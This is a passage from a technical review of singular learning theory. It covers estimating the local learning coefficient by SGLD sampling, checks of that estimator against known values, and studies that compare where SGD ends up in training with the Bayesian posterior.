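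One comparison used the loss landscape of 60 images of handwritten digits. One network had been trained on those images and another on 60,000, and both fitted the 60. The network trained on 60,000 had the smaller low-loss region, although it was far more accurate on new images. Its region was still the smaller one when the loss threshold was changed. The claim that solutions with larger regions generalise better therefore fails here, even though both solutions are in the same landscape.

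They also measured each network on the landscape of its own training set. The largest distance found in any direction followed a power law, $r_{\max}\propto D^{\alpha}$, where $D$ is the number of training examples and $\alpha$ is negative. The last column of this table shows how much the distance shrinks when the training set becomes a thousand times larger, calculated from their fitted values of $\alpha$.

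| Dataset and network | Test accuracy with 0.1% of the data | With all the data | Shrinkage of the largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 67.5% | 97.7% | 3.6 times |
| MNIST, convolutional | 70.5% | 99.1% | 1.8 times |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 19.7% | 52.8% | 10.4 times |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 23.0% | 75.5% | 5.0 times |

A modest change in distance changes the estimated volume enormously. If the distance falls by a factor of 3.6 in a network with 100,000 weights, the estimated volume falls by more than 55,000 orders of magnitude.

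These results show that comparing volumes across datasets is not a valid test of generalisation. More data lower the test error and shrink the volume, so smaller minima would appear to generalise better in a plot that combined training sets of different sizes. Larger minima would appear to generalise better if the plot instead compared networks trained on the same data with different batch sizes. Wrong labels also shrink the volume more than the same number of correct ones, so a small volume could mean either that a network has learned more or that it has memorised mistakes.

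Training on 60 images led to the larger region, which Fan and colleagues see as support for the selection claim. In the image datasets, on the landscape for a given amount of data, the network trained on that amount always had a larger volume than networks trained on more. But a preference for volume isn't needed to explain this. The other 59,940 images don't affect a run on only those 60, so any method that stops once it fits the 60 would be unlikely to find weights that also fit the rest.

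The pattern also had exceptions. In networks trained to separate points on a spiral or do arithmetic modulo 97, a larger dataset sometimes led to a smaller region than an even larger dataset did. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small minima could together have more volume than a few large ones. These differences were about as large as the variation between random seeds, so they may not be meaningful.

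The arithmetic task also showed grokking. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, the test accuracy rose sharply while the training loss barely changed. The volume shrank steadily throughout, so a smaller region again went with better generalisation, this time within a single training run on a fixed dataset.

Fan and colleagues didn't use a preconditioner, so their volume estimates probably reflect average curvature more than true volume. The results still count against the claim that flat minima generalise better, because the networks trained on more data were also sharper by most measures based on the distance to the edge.

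### Estimating λ by sampling

The learning coefficient can be estimated without measuring a volume, because the volume law determines the average loss at weights sampled from the posterior near a solution.

Let $x$ be the excess loss of a weight setting over the solution $w^*$. If the low-loss volume is proportional to $x^\lambda$, the amount of volume with an excess close to $x$ is proportional to $x^{\lambda-1}$. A tempered posterior multiplies this by $e^{-n\beta x}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $\beta$ sets how strongly the data count. The excess loss of a random sample therefore has the density

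$$p(x)\propto x^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta x}$$

This is a gamma distribution with mean $\lambda/(n\beta)$. Multiplying the average excess loss by $n\beta$ gives $\lambda$, so Lau and colleagues use the estimator

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}L(w_t)-L(w^*)\right),\qquad \beta=\frac1{\log n}$$

where $w_1,\dots,w_T$ are the sampled weights. With 50,000 examples, $\log n$ is 10.8 and $n\beta$ is about 4,621. If the sampled networks have an average loss 0.1 higher than the solution, the estimate is 462.

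The value of $\beta$ comes from Watanabe. It makes the average of $nL$ over the samples about $nL(w^*)+\lambda\log n$, which matches the leading terms of the free energy.

To get the samples, Lau and colleagues use SGLD with an added pull towards the solution:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\frac s2\Bigl(n\beta\,\nabla L_B(w_t)+\gamma\,(w_t-w^*)\Bigr)+\xi_t$$

Here $\nabla L_B$ is the minibatch gradient, and $s$ and $\xi_t$ are the step size and the added noise, as before. The pull, with strength $\gamma$, keeps the sampler from drifting to other solutions. The user must choose several settings, each of which can distort the estimate.

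| Setting | If it is too small | If it is too large |
|---|---|---|
| Step size $s$ | The sampler doesn't spread far enough, and the estimate is too low | The sampler becomes unstable, and the estimate is too high or infinite |
| Pull $\gamma$ | The sampler can wander to a lower loss, which can make the estimate negative | The pull outweighs the loss, and the estimate stops reflecting the landscape |
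| Number of steps | The loss is still rising when sampling ends, and the estimate is too low | The calculation takes longer than necessary |
| Steps discarded at the start | Samples from before the loss levels off make the estimate too low | Fewer samples remain for the average |

The user must also choose a minibatch size, because smaller batches make each step faster to compute but its gradient noisier. Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting, and check it by calculating how often an exact sampler would accept SGLD's steps. They aim for 90% to 95%. A lower rate indicates numerical error, so the steps should be smaller, although they mistakenly write the opposite.

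### What the pull does to the estimate

The pull towards the solution makes the estimate depend on curvature. In a direction with curvature $h$, the sampled weights have variance $1/(n\beta h+\gamma)$, so that direction contributes

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}$$

to $\hat\lambda$, compared with 1/2 to the true $\lambda$. The table shows the contributions to the estimate for 50,000 examples.

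| Curvature | True contribution | Estimate with $\gamma=1$ | Estimate with $\gamma=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 0.000001 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |

The estimator effectively counts the directions whose curvature is well above $\gamma/(n\beta)$. If training makes many shallow directions ten times shallower, $\hat\lambda$ falls although $\lambda$ stays the same. With limited data, the posterior itself behaves the same way, but a lower estimate still doesn't prove that the minimum is more degenerate.

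For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, Lau and colleagues found that optimiser settings that gave higher test accuracy also gave lower $\hat\lambda$. A change in curvature alone could produce the same pattern, which makes this evidence on test error harder to interpret.

### Tests against known values

The estimator can be checked on deep linear networks, because Aoyagi published an exact formula for their learning coefficients in 2024. Suppose a network has 1,000 inputs and ten layers of 1,000 neurons, and the product of its ten weight matrices must equal a given invertible matrix. The network has ten million weights, so a nondegenerate minimum would have $\lambda=5$ million. Fixing the product imposes only one million independent constraints, so the true value is 500,000.

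Furman and Lau generated many random networks of this type, with up to 100 million weights. The estimates closely followed the exact values across the whole range of sizes. They remained accurate when sampling started from a solution found by SGD rather than the exact one.

One limit of the test is that Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest coefficient among all the best solutions, while the estimates describe one randomly chosen solution. Furman and Lau expected the two to be close but couldn't be certain. The sampler also needed different settings for networks of different sizes. Lau and colleagues based their advice on choosing these settings largely on experience with deep linear networks, and it is harder to check how well the advice works for other networks.

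Nobody knows the true $\lambda$ of the ReLU network that Furman and Lau tested, so they could only compare the estimates of two samplers. The network had two hidden layers of 20 neurons, and they used between 100 and 100,000 training examples. SGLD gave almost the same estimates as a slower sampler that uses all the data at every step and corrects its numerical errors. Minibatch gradients therefore had little effect on the estimates in this network, but both samplers could still be wrong about $\lambda$.

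They also rescaled the layers of small ReLU networks by factors covering eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate stayed the same, as it should. But they had to adjust each layer's step size by hand, using the known rescaling factor. In an ordinary network the right adjustment is unknown, and without it the sampler can need impractically small steps.

### Why absolute values are unreliable

The estimator's formula suggests another reason for caution with large networks. A classifier that gives all ten classes of CIFAR-10 equal probability has a loss of $\log 10$, or about 2.3. With 50,000 images, any sampler that stays among networks with a lower loss than that would produce a $\hat\lambda$ below about 10,600. For ResNet18, $d/2$ is about 5.5 million, so any such estimate would look like extreme degeneracy.

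The volume law applies in the limit of small tolerances, and a sampler with such an average loss is far from that limit. Published estimates below $d/2$ are therefore weaker evidence of degeneracy than they seem. The radial estimator's slope of $d/2$ is likewise weak evidence against degeneracy.

Lau and colleagues accept that they can't calibrate their values for ResNet18 and recommend comparing only networks that share a context, which in practice means the same architecture, data and sampler settings. Neither the ratio of $\hat\lambda$ to the number of weights nor a comparison of estimates from two studies with different settings meets this condition.

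### Following one network through training

The condition is easiest to meet with successive checkpoints of a single network. Furman and Lau tried this with a deep linear network, using a modified version of the estimator. As training moved from one saddle point to the next, the loss fell and the estimate rose in steps. The rank of the network's matrix also increases at each stage, so here there was independent evidence that the estimate reflected a real change.

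Comparing estimates from different points in training can still mislead, because a checkpoint often isn't at a minimum. If the loss still slopes downwards there, the sampler reaches weights with lower loss than the checkpoint, and the estimate can be negative.

Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, starts from an alternative that Imai proposed in 2019. The gamma distribution has variance $\lambda/(n\beta)^2$, so the spread of the sampled losses also gives an estimate:

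$$\hat\lambda=(n\beta)^2\,\operatorname{Var}\bigl(L(w_t)\bigr)$$

This doesn't require a reference loss. But to save time, researchers usually evaluate each sampled network on a minibatch, and the choice of minibatch adds noise. The noise mostly cancels in an average, but it adds to a variance, and the factor $(n\beta)^2$ magnifies it.

Cai measures this unwanted part by evaluating each sampled network on $N$ separate minibatches. Let $\bar L_t$ be the average of the $N$ losses and $s_t^2$ their variance. The corrected estimate is

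$$(n\beta)^2\left(\operatorname{Var}(\bar L_t)-\Bigl\langle\frac{s_t^2}{N}\Bigr\rangle\right)$$

In a test on the loss $w^2$, where $\lambda=1/2$, Cai added noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 and used 64 evaluations per sample with $n\beta=10{,}000$. By the formula, the noise adds 6.25 to the estimate. The estimate was 6.83 before the correction and 0.58 after it. Most of the remaining error came from the sampler's finite step size, which the correction doesn't address.

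Cai then trained five small networks on MNIST and compared several estimates at the same checkpoints. The values are averages over the five networks.

| Estimate | After 1 pass | After 40 passes | After 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, relative to the checkpoint | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Average loss, relative to the lowest sampled loss | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Average loss, relative to the lowest loss sampled at the final checkpoint | 4,323 | 503 | 91 |
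| Variance, uncorrected | 3,084 | 801 | 559 |
| Variance, corrected | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |

Between 40 and 100 passes, two of the estimates rose and three fell, so they conflict on whether the networks were becoming more or less complex, even though the architecture and data stayed the same. Minibatch noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance at 40 passes, and its later decline hid a rise in the part that came from the landscape.

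The late rise in the corrected variance appeared in 19 of 20 combinations of network and strength of pull, but its size ranged from about 5 to about 100 depending on the pull. The rise disappeared when Cai removed the part of the loss that was linear in the weights. On a perfectly straight slope, which has no curvature and no minimum, the variance estimate is still positive and the standard estimate is negative by the same amount. Part of the rise may therefore reflect the slope at the checkpoints rather than degeneracy.

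Cai tested only one type of network on one dataset, so the size of these effects for other networks and datasets is unknown. A trend in $\hat\lambda$ is easiest to trust late in training, when the checkpoints are close to a minimum, and when it persists under different strengths of pull and different reference losses. Early in training, a large change in the estimate may only mean that the loss is still falling steeply.

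## Direct comparisons of SGD with Bayesian sampling

An estimate of λ describes the solution that one training run reached. It doesn't show how often other runs would reach the same solution, or whether a Bayesian sampler would. To find that out, researchers have to train many networks and compare the results with the posterior.

### Counting functions

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared SGD with Bayesian sampling one function at a time. In their main experiment, networks learned from 10,000 images to tell odd digits from even ones. Two networks counted as computing the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test images, so there were $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible functions.

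Mingard and colleagues trained a million networks from different random starting weights to estimate how often SGD finds each function. Each network had two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, and training stopped after the first pass through the data that left no training errors.

The Bayesian probability of a function is the fraction of random networks that compute it, among those that fit the training images. Sampling random networks until some fit all 10,000 images is impractical, so they used a Gaussian process instead. As layers get wider, a random network's outputs on any set of images approach a joint Gaussian distribution, and the architecture determines how strongly the outputs for two images correlate. Standard formulas then give the distribution of the test outputs for any set of training labels. They drew a million samples from this distribution and used the sign of each output as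 the predicted label.

SGD's networks misclassified 1.88% of the test images on average, and the Gaussian process misclassified 1.61%. The two methods found 913 functions in common, which made up 97.7% of SGD's results and 99.96% of the Gaussian process's. A few tens of functions made up 90% of each method's results, and the two estimates of a function's probability typically differed by less than a factor of ten.

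This test is much stricter than comparing average accuracies, but it doesn't provide 913 separate confirmations. Errors on different images were roughly independent, so if 8% of networks get one image wrong and 5% get another wrong, about 0.4% get both wrong. The probability of every function then follows from 100 error rates, one for each image, and most of these must be small because the average is below 2%. The agreement therefore mainly means that networks from both methods misclassify the same few images at similar rates.

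### What the approximations assume

The Gaussian process matches a random network exactly only at infinite width. It also treats the labels as numerical targets, −1 and 1. A network that outputs 0.01 for every odd digit and −0.01 for every even one would pass guess and check, but it would have little weight in this posterior because its outputs are far from the targets. This may partly explain why the Gaussian process did as well as SGD, while Peleg and Hein's guessed networks made more than four times as many errors as trained ones. The amount of data may matter too, since Peleg and Hein used only 16 images. Mingard and colleagues found that the agreement improved as they increased the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

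For networks trained on the cross-entropy loss, "Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost" uses a posterior that requires only that a function classify the training data correctly. This posterior has no exact formula, so the paper approximates it, and only for functions that the optimiser had already found. The comparison therefore can't reveal a function that has high posterior probability but that the optimiser didn't find.

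The agreement also depends on the data. With random labels on 20% of the training images, the average test error was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for the Gaussian process. Functions found by both methods still made up 99.3% of the Gaussian process's results but only 24.3% of the optimiser's, so most of the optimiser's results were functions that the Gaussian process didn't produce.

Mingard and colleagues explain this by how much the functions differ in volume. With correct labels, some functions have a volume many orders of magnitude larger than others, and this difference can outweigh everything else that affects where training ends. Random labels make the differences smaller, so other influences matter more.

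Training settings affected the error even with correct labels. Adam's average error rose from 1.13% with batches of 32 to 2.67% with batches of 512, although the posterior is the same for both. Quadrupling the learning rate brought the error back down to 2.14%. These differences are small compared with the gap between the networks' error and chance, which is 50% here, but they are as large as the effects that theories of minibatch noise try to explain.

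### Agreement without minibatch noise

Training stopped at the first pass without errors, so SGD had no time to settle into a long-run distribution. Mingard and colleagues warn that comparisons with Langevin dynamics may hold only on "prohibitively long time-scales". They prefer the explanation that training tends to reach functions with large volumes from more starting points. On this account, the important randomness comes from the starting weights rather than the minibatches.

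One of their comparisons, which used the neural tangent kernel, supports this. The kernel approximates gradient descent on an infinitely wide network with infinitely small steps, so it has no minibatch noise. Its average error was 1.69%, and the functions it produced made up 77.5% of the Gaussian process's results.

Mingard and colleagues cite a proof by Matthews and colleagues that the agreement can be exact for linear models without noise. One example has the loss $(w_1+w_2-1)^2$, with both starting weights drawn from the same Gaussian distribution. The gradient always has two equal components, so gradient descent moves $w_1+w_2$ to 1 and leaves $w_1-w_2$ unchanged. The Bayesian sampler uses that Gaussian as its prior and keeps only weights with zero loss. This also sets the sum to 1, and it doesn't change the distribution of the difference, which is independent of the sum. Gradient descent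 and the Bayesian sampler therefore produce the same distribution of weights.

So SGD can agree with the posterior even if noise doesn't affect which solution SGD reaches. In this example, the agreement also can't be evidence that SGD is biased toward low λ, because λ is 1/2 at every solution.

### The same functions from different weights

A Gaussian process has outputs but no weights, so its samples have no learning coefficient. Comparing functions can also miss large differences in weights. For example, on the landscape $w_1^4w_2^2$, every zero-loss setting of the weights computes the same function. SGD could stay on the line where λ is 1/2 while the posterior put almost all its mass near the line where λ is 1/4, and the functions would still agree perfectly.

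The functions match only on the chosen test images, so two networks that give the same 100 labels can differ in their confidence and in their answers to other images. Mingard and colleagues' results support the view that volume in weight space strongly influences which labels SGD produces, but researchers have to compare the weights themselves to learn whether SGD favours degenerate solutions.

### Late training as diffusion through a porous medium

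Earlier theories of SGD's weights relied on simplifying assumptions about the gradient noise or the shape of the minima. Smith and Le's *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) relates SGD to Langevin sampling, assuming that gradient noise is constant and equally strong in every direction. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei's *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes SGD with a constant learning rate as moving to an optimum and then bouncing around it, and uses this bouncing to approximate the posterior. Hennick and De Baerdemacker object that the second theory requires quadratic minima, and try to extend it to degenerate ones.

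Where the loss is flat, a particle with Langevin noise moves a distance proportional to $\sqrt t$ in time $t$. Late in training, the networks that Hennick and De Baerdemacker studied moved away from their starting weights more slowly than that. Diffusion through a porous medium slows in a similar way, because dead ends and narrow channels obstruct the particles. The two researchers therefore model late training as diffusion through such a medium, with the low-loss weights as its pores.

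| Quantity | Definition | Meaning in the model |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Low-loss volume grows like $\varepsilon^\lambda$ | Dimension of the medium |
| Spectral dimension $d_s$ | Volume visited grows like $t^{d_s/2}$ | How quickly SGD explores |
| Walk dimension $d_{\text{walk}}$ | Distance grows like $t^{1/d_{\text{walk}}}$ | How strongly the medium slows SGD |

A relation from the physics of porous media connects them:

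$$d_{\text{walk}}=\frac{2\lambda}{d_s}$$

With $\lambda=40$ and $d_s=20$, the walk dimension is 4, so SGD takes 16 times as long to double its distance, compared with four times as long on a flat loss landscape.

The next step is to average the motion over regions of some size $\xi$. Crossing such a region takes a time of about $\xi^{d_{\text{walk}}}$. A diffusion coefficient is a squared distance divided by a time, which gives

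$$D_\xi=\xi^{\,2-2\lambda/d_s}$$

If $D_\xi$ is constant in some part of the weight space, the downhill flow and the diffusion cancel as they do in Langevin dynamics. The local steady state is then

$$p_s(w)\propto e^{-\gamma L(w)/D_\xi}$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the downhill pull. With $\gamma=1$ and $m$ training examples, the posterior is

$$p(w\mid\text{data})\propto\varphi(w)\,p_s(w)^{mD_\xi}$$

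SGD's distribution is therefore a tempered version of the posterior, in which λ and $d_s$ determine how much weight the data have. Hennick and De Baerdemacker interpret the tempering as a correction for how easily SGD can reach each region. In the abstract of their conference version, they limit the result to "vanilla SGD" and add that the steady state may not exist.

They also derive that the time SGD takes to leave a small region around a degenerate point is proportional to $\varepsilon^\lambda/(DC)$, where $D$ is the diffusion coefficient and $C$ measures how accessible the exits are. At a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 1/2 makes this time ten times as long if $D$ and $C$ stay the same. In the model, SGD stays longer in low-$\lambda$ regions because they contain more low-loss volume.

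### The two-moons test

To compare SGD with the posterior, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained 500 networks to classify points in two moons, a standard toy dataset of two interleaved crescents, here with 512 points. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons. They discarded runs that hadn't converged, estimated λ for the rest, and used SGLD to approximate the posterior. Then they clustered the solutions and compared the shares of SGD and SGLD solutions in each cluster.

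SGD mostly found solutions at the lower end of the range of λ. Before tempering, SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did. After tempering with $\xi=0.5$, the two distributions nearly matched, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009. For two clusters, a divergence of that size would be the difference between a 50–50 split and a 57–43 split.

The divergence of 0.009 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hennick and De Baerdemacker selected $\xi$ by checking how it affected the divergence between SGD's observed distribution and the one their theory gives. The 0.009 therefore measures how well the theory fits after an adjustment, not how well it predicts new results. Adjusting one number can greatly improve the fit when there are few clusters. Suppose SGD put 80% of its solutions in one of two clusters and the posterior put 60% there. Raising SGD's two shares to the power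 0.29 and rescaling them to add up to one would make them match the posterior's. A better test would fix $\xi$ on one dataset and use it on another.

The reference posterior also depended on SGD. The SGLD runs started from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and the lowest λ, on the grounds that the posterior should concentrate there. If a sampler stays near its starting point, it will find posterior mass at low λ because it started there. Runs started from points chosen independently of SGD would show whether the posterior has more mass in regions SGD never reached.

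SGD had probably not reached a steady state either. With batches of 128, each pass takes four steps, so 200 passes are 800 steps. In Corlouer and Macé's simulations, 5,000 steps weren't enough for SGD to finish drifting along a valley in a model with two weights, and these networks have more than 4,000 weights. The differences between the 500 solutions could come mostly from their starting weights.

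Finally, the steady-state formula assumes that $D_\xi$, and so in practice λ, is constant in the region it describes. It gives SGD's distribution within such a region, but not how likely SGD is to end up in one region rather than another with a different λ. It therefore can't explain any preference SGD may have for low λ.

### Whether λ explains the motion

Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested the diffusion model on larger networks too, including small language models that they trained further on short stories. They found $d_s$ by fitting a straight line:

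$$\log R(t)=\frac{d_s}{2\lambda}\log t+c$$

where $R(t)$ is the distance from the starting weights. The fits were very close, but they mainly confirm that distance follows a power law. The data determine the slope, and multiplying the slope by $2\lambda$ gives $d_s$. For a model with one million weights, the slope was 0.33 and the estimate of λ was 32, which gives $d_s\approx21$. If the estimate of λ had been 320, $d_s$ would have come out at about 214 and the line would have fitted just as well.

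The same problem affects their prediction that $d_s$ is at most λ, which they report as confirmed. When λ is roughly constant, this only means that the slope is at most 1/2, whatever the value of λ, so any process that slows down enough would satisfy it.

Networks with similar estimates of λ can have very different estimates of the spectral dimension, $d_s$. Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained 50 networks on handwritten digits with the same architecture and settings, changing only the starting weights. The estimates of λ all fell between 18 and 24, but those of $d_s$ ranged from −0.3 to 15.5. A true spectral dimension cannot be negative, and they attribute the negative values to negative estimates of λ early in training.

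Using λ as the dimension of the medium is also questionable. Suppose a loss depends on only one of three weights and equals $w_1^2$. The solutions form a plane, and a Langevin particle moves freely along it, so $d_s=2$ and $d_{\text{walk}}=2$. The physical relation correctly gives $d_{\text{walk}}=2$ if the medium's dimension is that of the plane, 2. Substituting $\lambda=1/2$ gives $d_{\text{walk}}=1/2$, so distance would grow like $t^2$. The substitution fails because λ depends on the directions that lead out of the solution set, but the particle moves freely only along directions within it.

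Whether $D_\xi$ rises or falls with λ also depends on $\xi$. Hennick and De Baerdemacker write that diffusion is faster when λ is small. This holds at $\xi=2$, where $D_\xi$ falls from 1 to 1/4 as λ rises from $d_s$ to $2d_s$. At $\xi=0.5$, the value in the two-moons test, the same increase in λ raises $D_\xi$ from 1 to 4.

### The missing noise in flat directions

The theory assumes large batches and noise that spreads the weights evenly along degenerate directions. But minibatch noise fades in those directions. Hennick and De Baerdemacker start from noise proportional to the Hessian, then replace it with noise that is equally strong in every direction. They justify this replacement by proving that the difference between the two shrinks to zero as the learning rate falls or the batch size grows.

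Lowering the learning rate brings SGD's noise closer to an approximation with the same strength in every direction, but only because all the noise shrinks. Suppose the noise has strength 0.001 in a steep direction and zero in a flat one. The closest single value is 0.0005, which halves the noise in the steep direction and adds noise to the flat direction, where there was none. With a learning rate a hundred times lower, every number is a hundred times smaller, but the approximation is just as wrong relative to the noise. The error matters because noise along flat directions determines whether SGD can wander through a degenerate region at all. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* found runs that stopped at such a region, which looks like slow diffusion but has a different cause.

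### Natural gradient descent

The posterior depends on the data, the model and the prior, but not on the optimiser. If the posterior alone determined where training ends, changing the optimiser would not change λ. In *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD*, Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) tested whether λ depends on the optimiser.

Natural gradient descent (NGD) multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix $F$, which is close to the Hessian near a good solution:

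$$w_{k+1}=w_k-\eta\,(F+\kappa I)^{-1}\nabla L(w_k)$$

NGD takes relatively longer steps in directions where the loss curves little. The constant $\kappa$ prevents the steps from becoming infinite in flat directions. If $\kappa$ is very large, NGD scales every direction nearly equally and behaves like SGD.

Saghir and colleagues trained fully connected and convolutional networks on images of digits and clothing. Across a range of network sizes, NGD reached solutions with higher estimates of λ and a higher Hessian trace than SGD did. Reducing $\kappa$, which makes NGD less like SGD, raised the estimates of λ further.

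In another experiment, they trained a network with SGD until its loss and estimated λ had stabilised, then continued from the same weights with either SGD or NGD. λ often rose under NGD, while it stayed steady or rose more slowly under SGD. Raising the learning rate made λ rise faster under NGD but not under SGD, so larger steps alone don't explain the result. Different starting points don't explain it either, because both runs continued from the same weights.

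Noise is one possible explanation. If the covariance of the minibatch noise is $cH$ and $F$ is close to $H$, multiplying by $F^{-1}$ changes the covariance to about $cH^{-1}$. In a direction with curvature 0.01, the variance is $0.01c$ for SGD and $100c$ for NGD without smoothing, so NGD has much more noise to push it out of a flat region. Saghir and colleagues don't test this explanation separately. They conclude that NGD guides the weights away from degenerate solutions, and that its step size is not the cause.

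The estimator is sensitive to curvature, so NGD's sharper solutions could have higher estimates even if the true λ is the same. The comparison is also easiest to interpret when both networks have the same training loss.

If the difference is real, SGD and NGD can't both be sampling from the same posterior. SGD could still be sampling from it, but then we would need to explain why SGD in particular does.

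Hennick and De Baerdemacker's comparison of SGD with Adam also shows an effect of the optimiser, but in the opposite direction. On handwritten digits, the average estimate of λ was 3.1 for Adam and 12.5 for SGD, with wide variation between runs. Despite its lower λ, Adam generalised less well, with an average test accuracy of 90.4%, compared with 94.1% for SGD.

They suggest that λ is tied to the measure of distance between weights that applies to SGD, and that Adam changes this measure. But the true λ doesn't depend on distances, so Adam can change which solution training reaches but not the λ of a given solution. The result therefore counts against using λ, at least as currently estimated, to compare the accuracy of networks trained with different optimisers.

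### λ as a description of the solution

λ can be defended without any of these comparisons. Hennick and De Baerdemacker call the exponents behind λ geometric invariants of the loss at a point, so the exponents don't depend on how training reached that point.

In the landscape $w_1^4w_2^2$, if SGD stops on the line where λ is 1/2, 1/2 is the correct value for that solution, even though the posterior favours the other line. SGLD serves here only to explore the loss near the trained weights.

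The defence works for some of the claims that interpretability researchers make, but not for others.

| Claim | Does it need a link between SGD and the posterior? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One trained network is more degenerate than another | No | Reliable estimates under the same settings |
| A component of a network responds to certain data | No | A sampler that explores the loss near the trained weights |
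| A jump in λ marks a change in the network's internal mechanism | No | Independent evidence about the mechanism |
| Training chose a mechanism because its λ was low | Yes | Evidence that a rival mechanism with higher λ was within reach |
| More data will make training switch to another mechanism | Yes | Accurate free energies for both mechanisms |

The second row includes Gordon, Murfet and colleagues' work on how the components of a language model respond to changes in the data. This work starts from the trained weights, so it would be just as valid for a network trained with NGD. The claim in the third row also stands, but the defence doesn't establish it. Although λ is a geometric invariant, researchers still have to show that it measures internal structure by examining the network in other ways when λ changes.

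The last two claims are about which solution training will reach, so geometry at one solution can't settle them. Chen and colleagues make this kind of claim when they hypothesize that every transition in training has a counterpart in the posterior. Even if SGD corresponded perfectly to the posterior, λ might not be enough to predict a transition. The post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* points out that the formulas for unlimited data can have very large errors with finite data, because networks have so many dimensions.

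The difference matters most before a network is trained. If two mechanisms fit the training data equally well, researchers can study a trained network to find out which one it uses. To predict the mechanism before training, they would need to know what determines which one the optimiser reaches, and they can't infer that from one mechanism having a lower λ.
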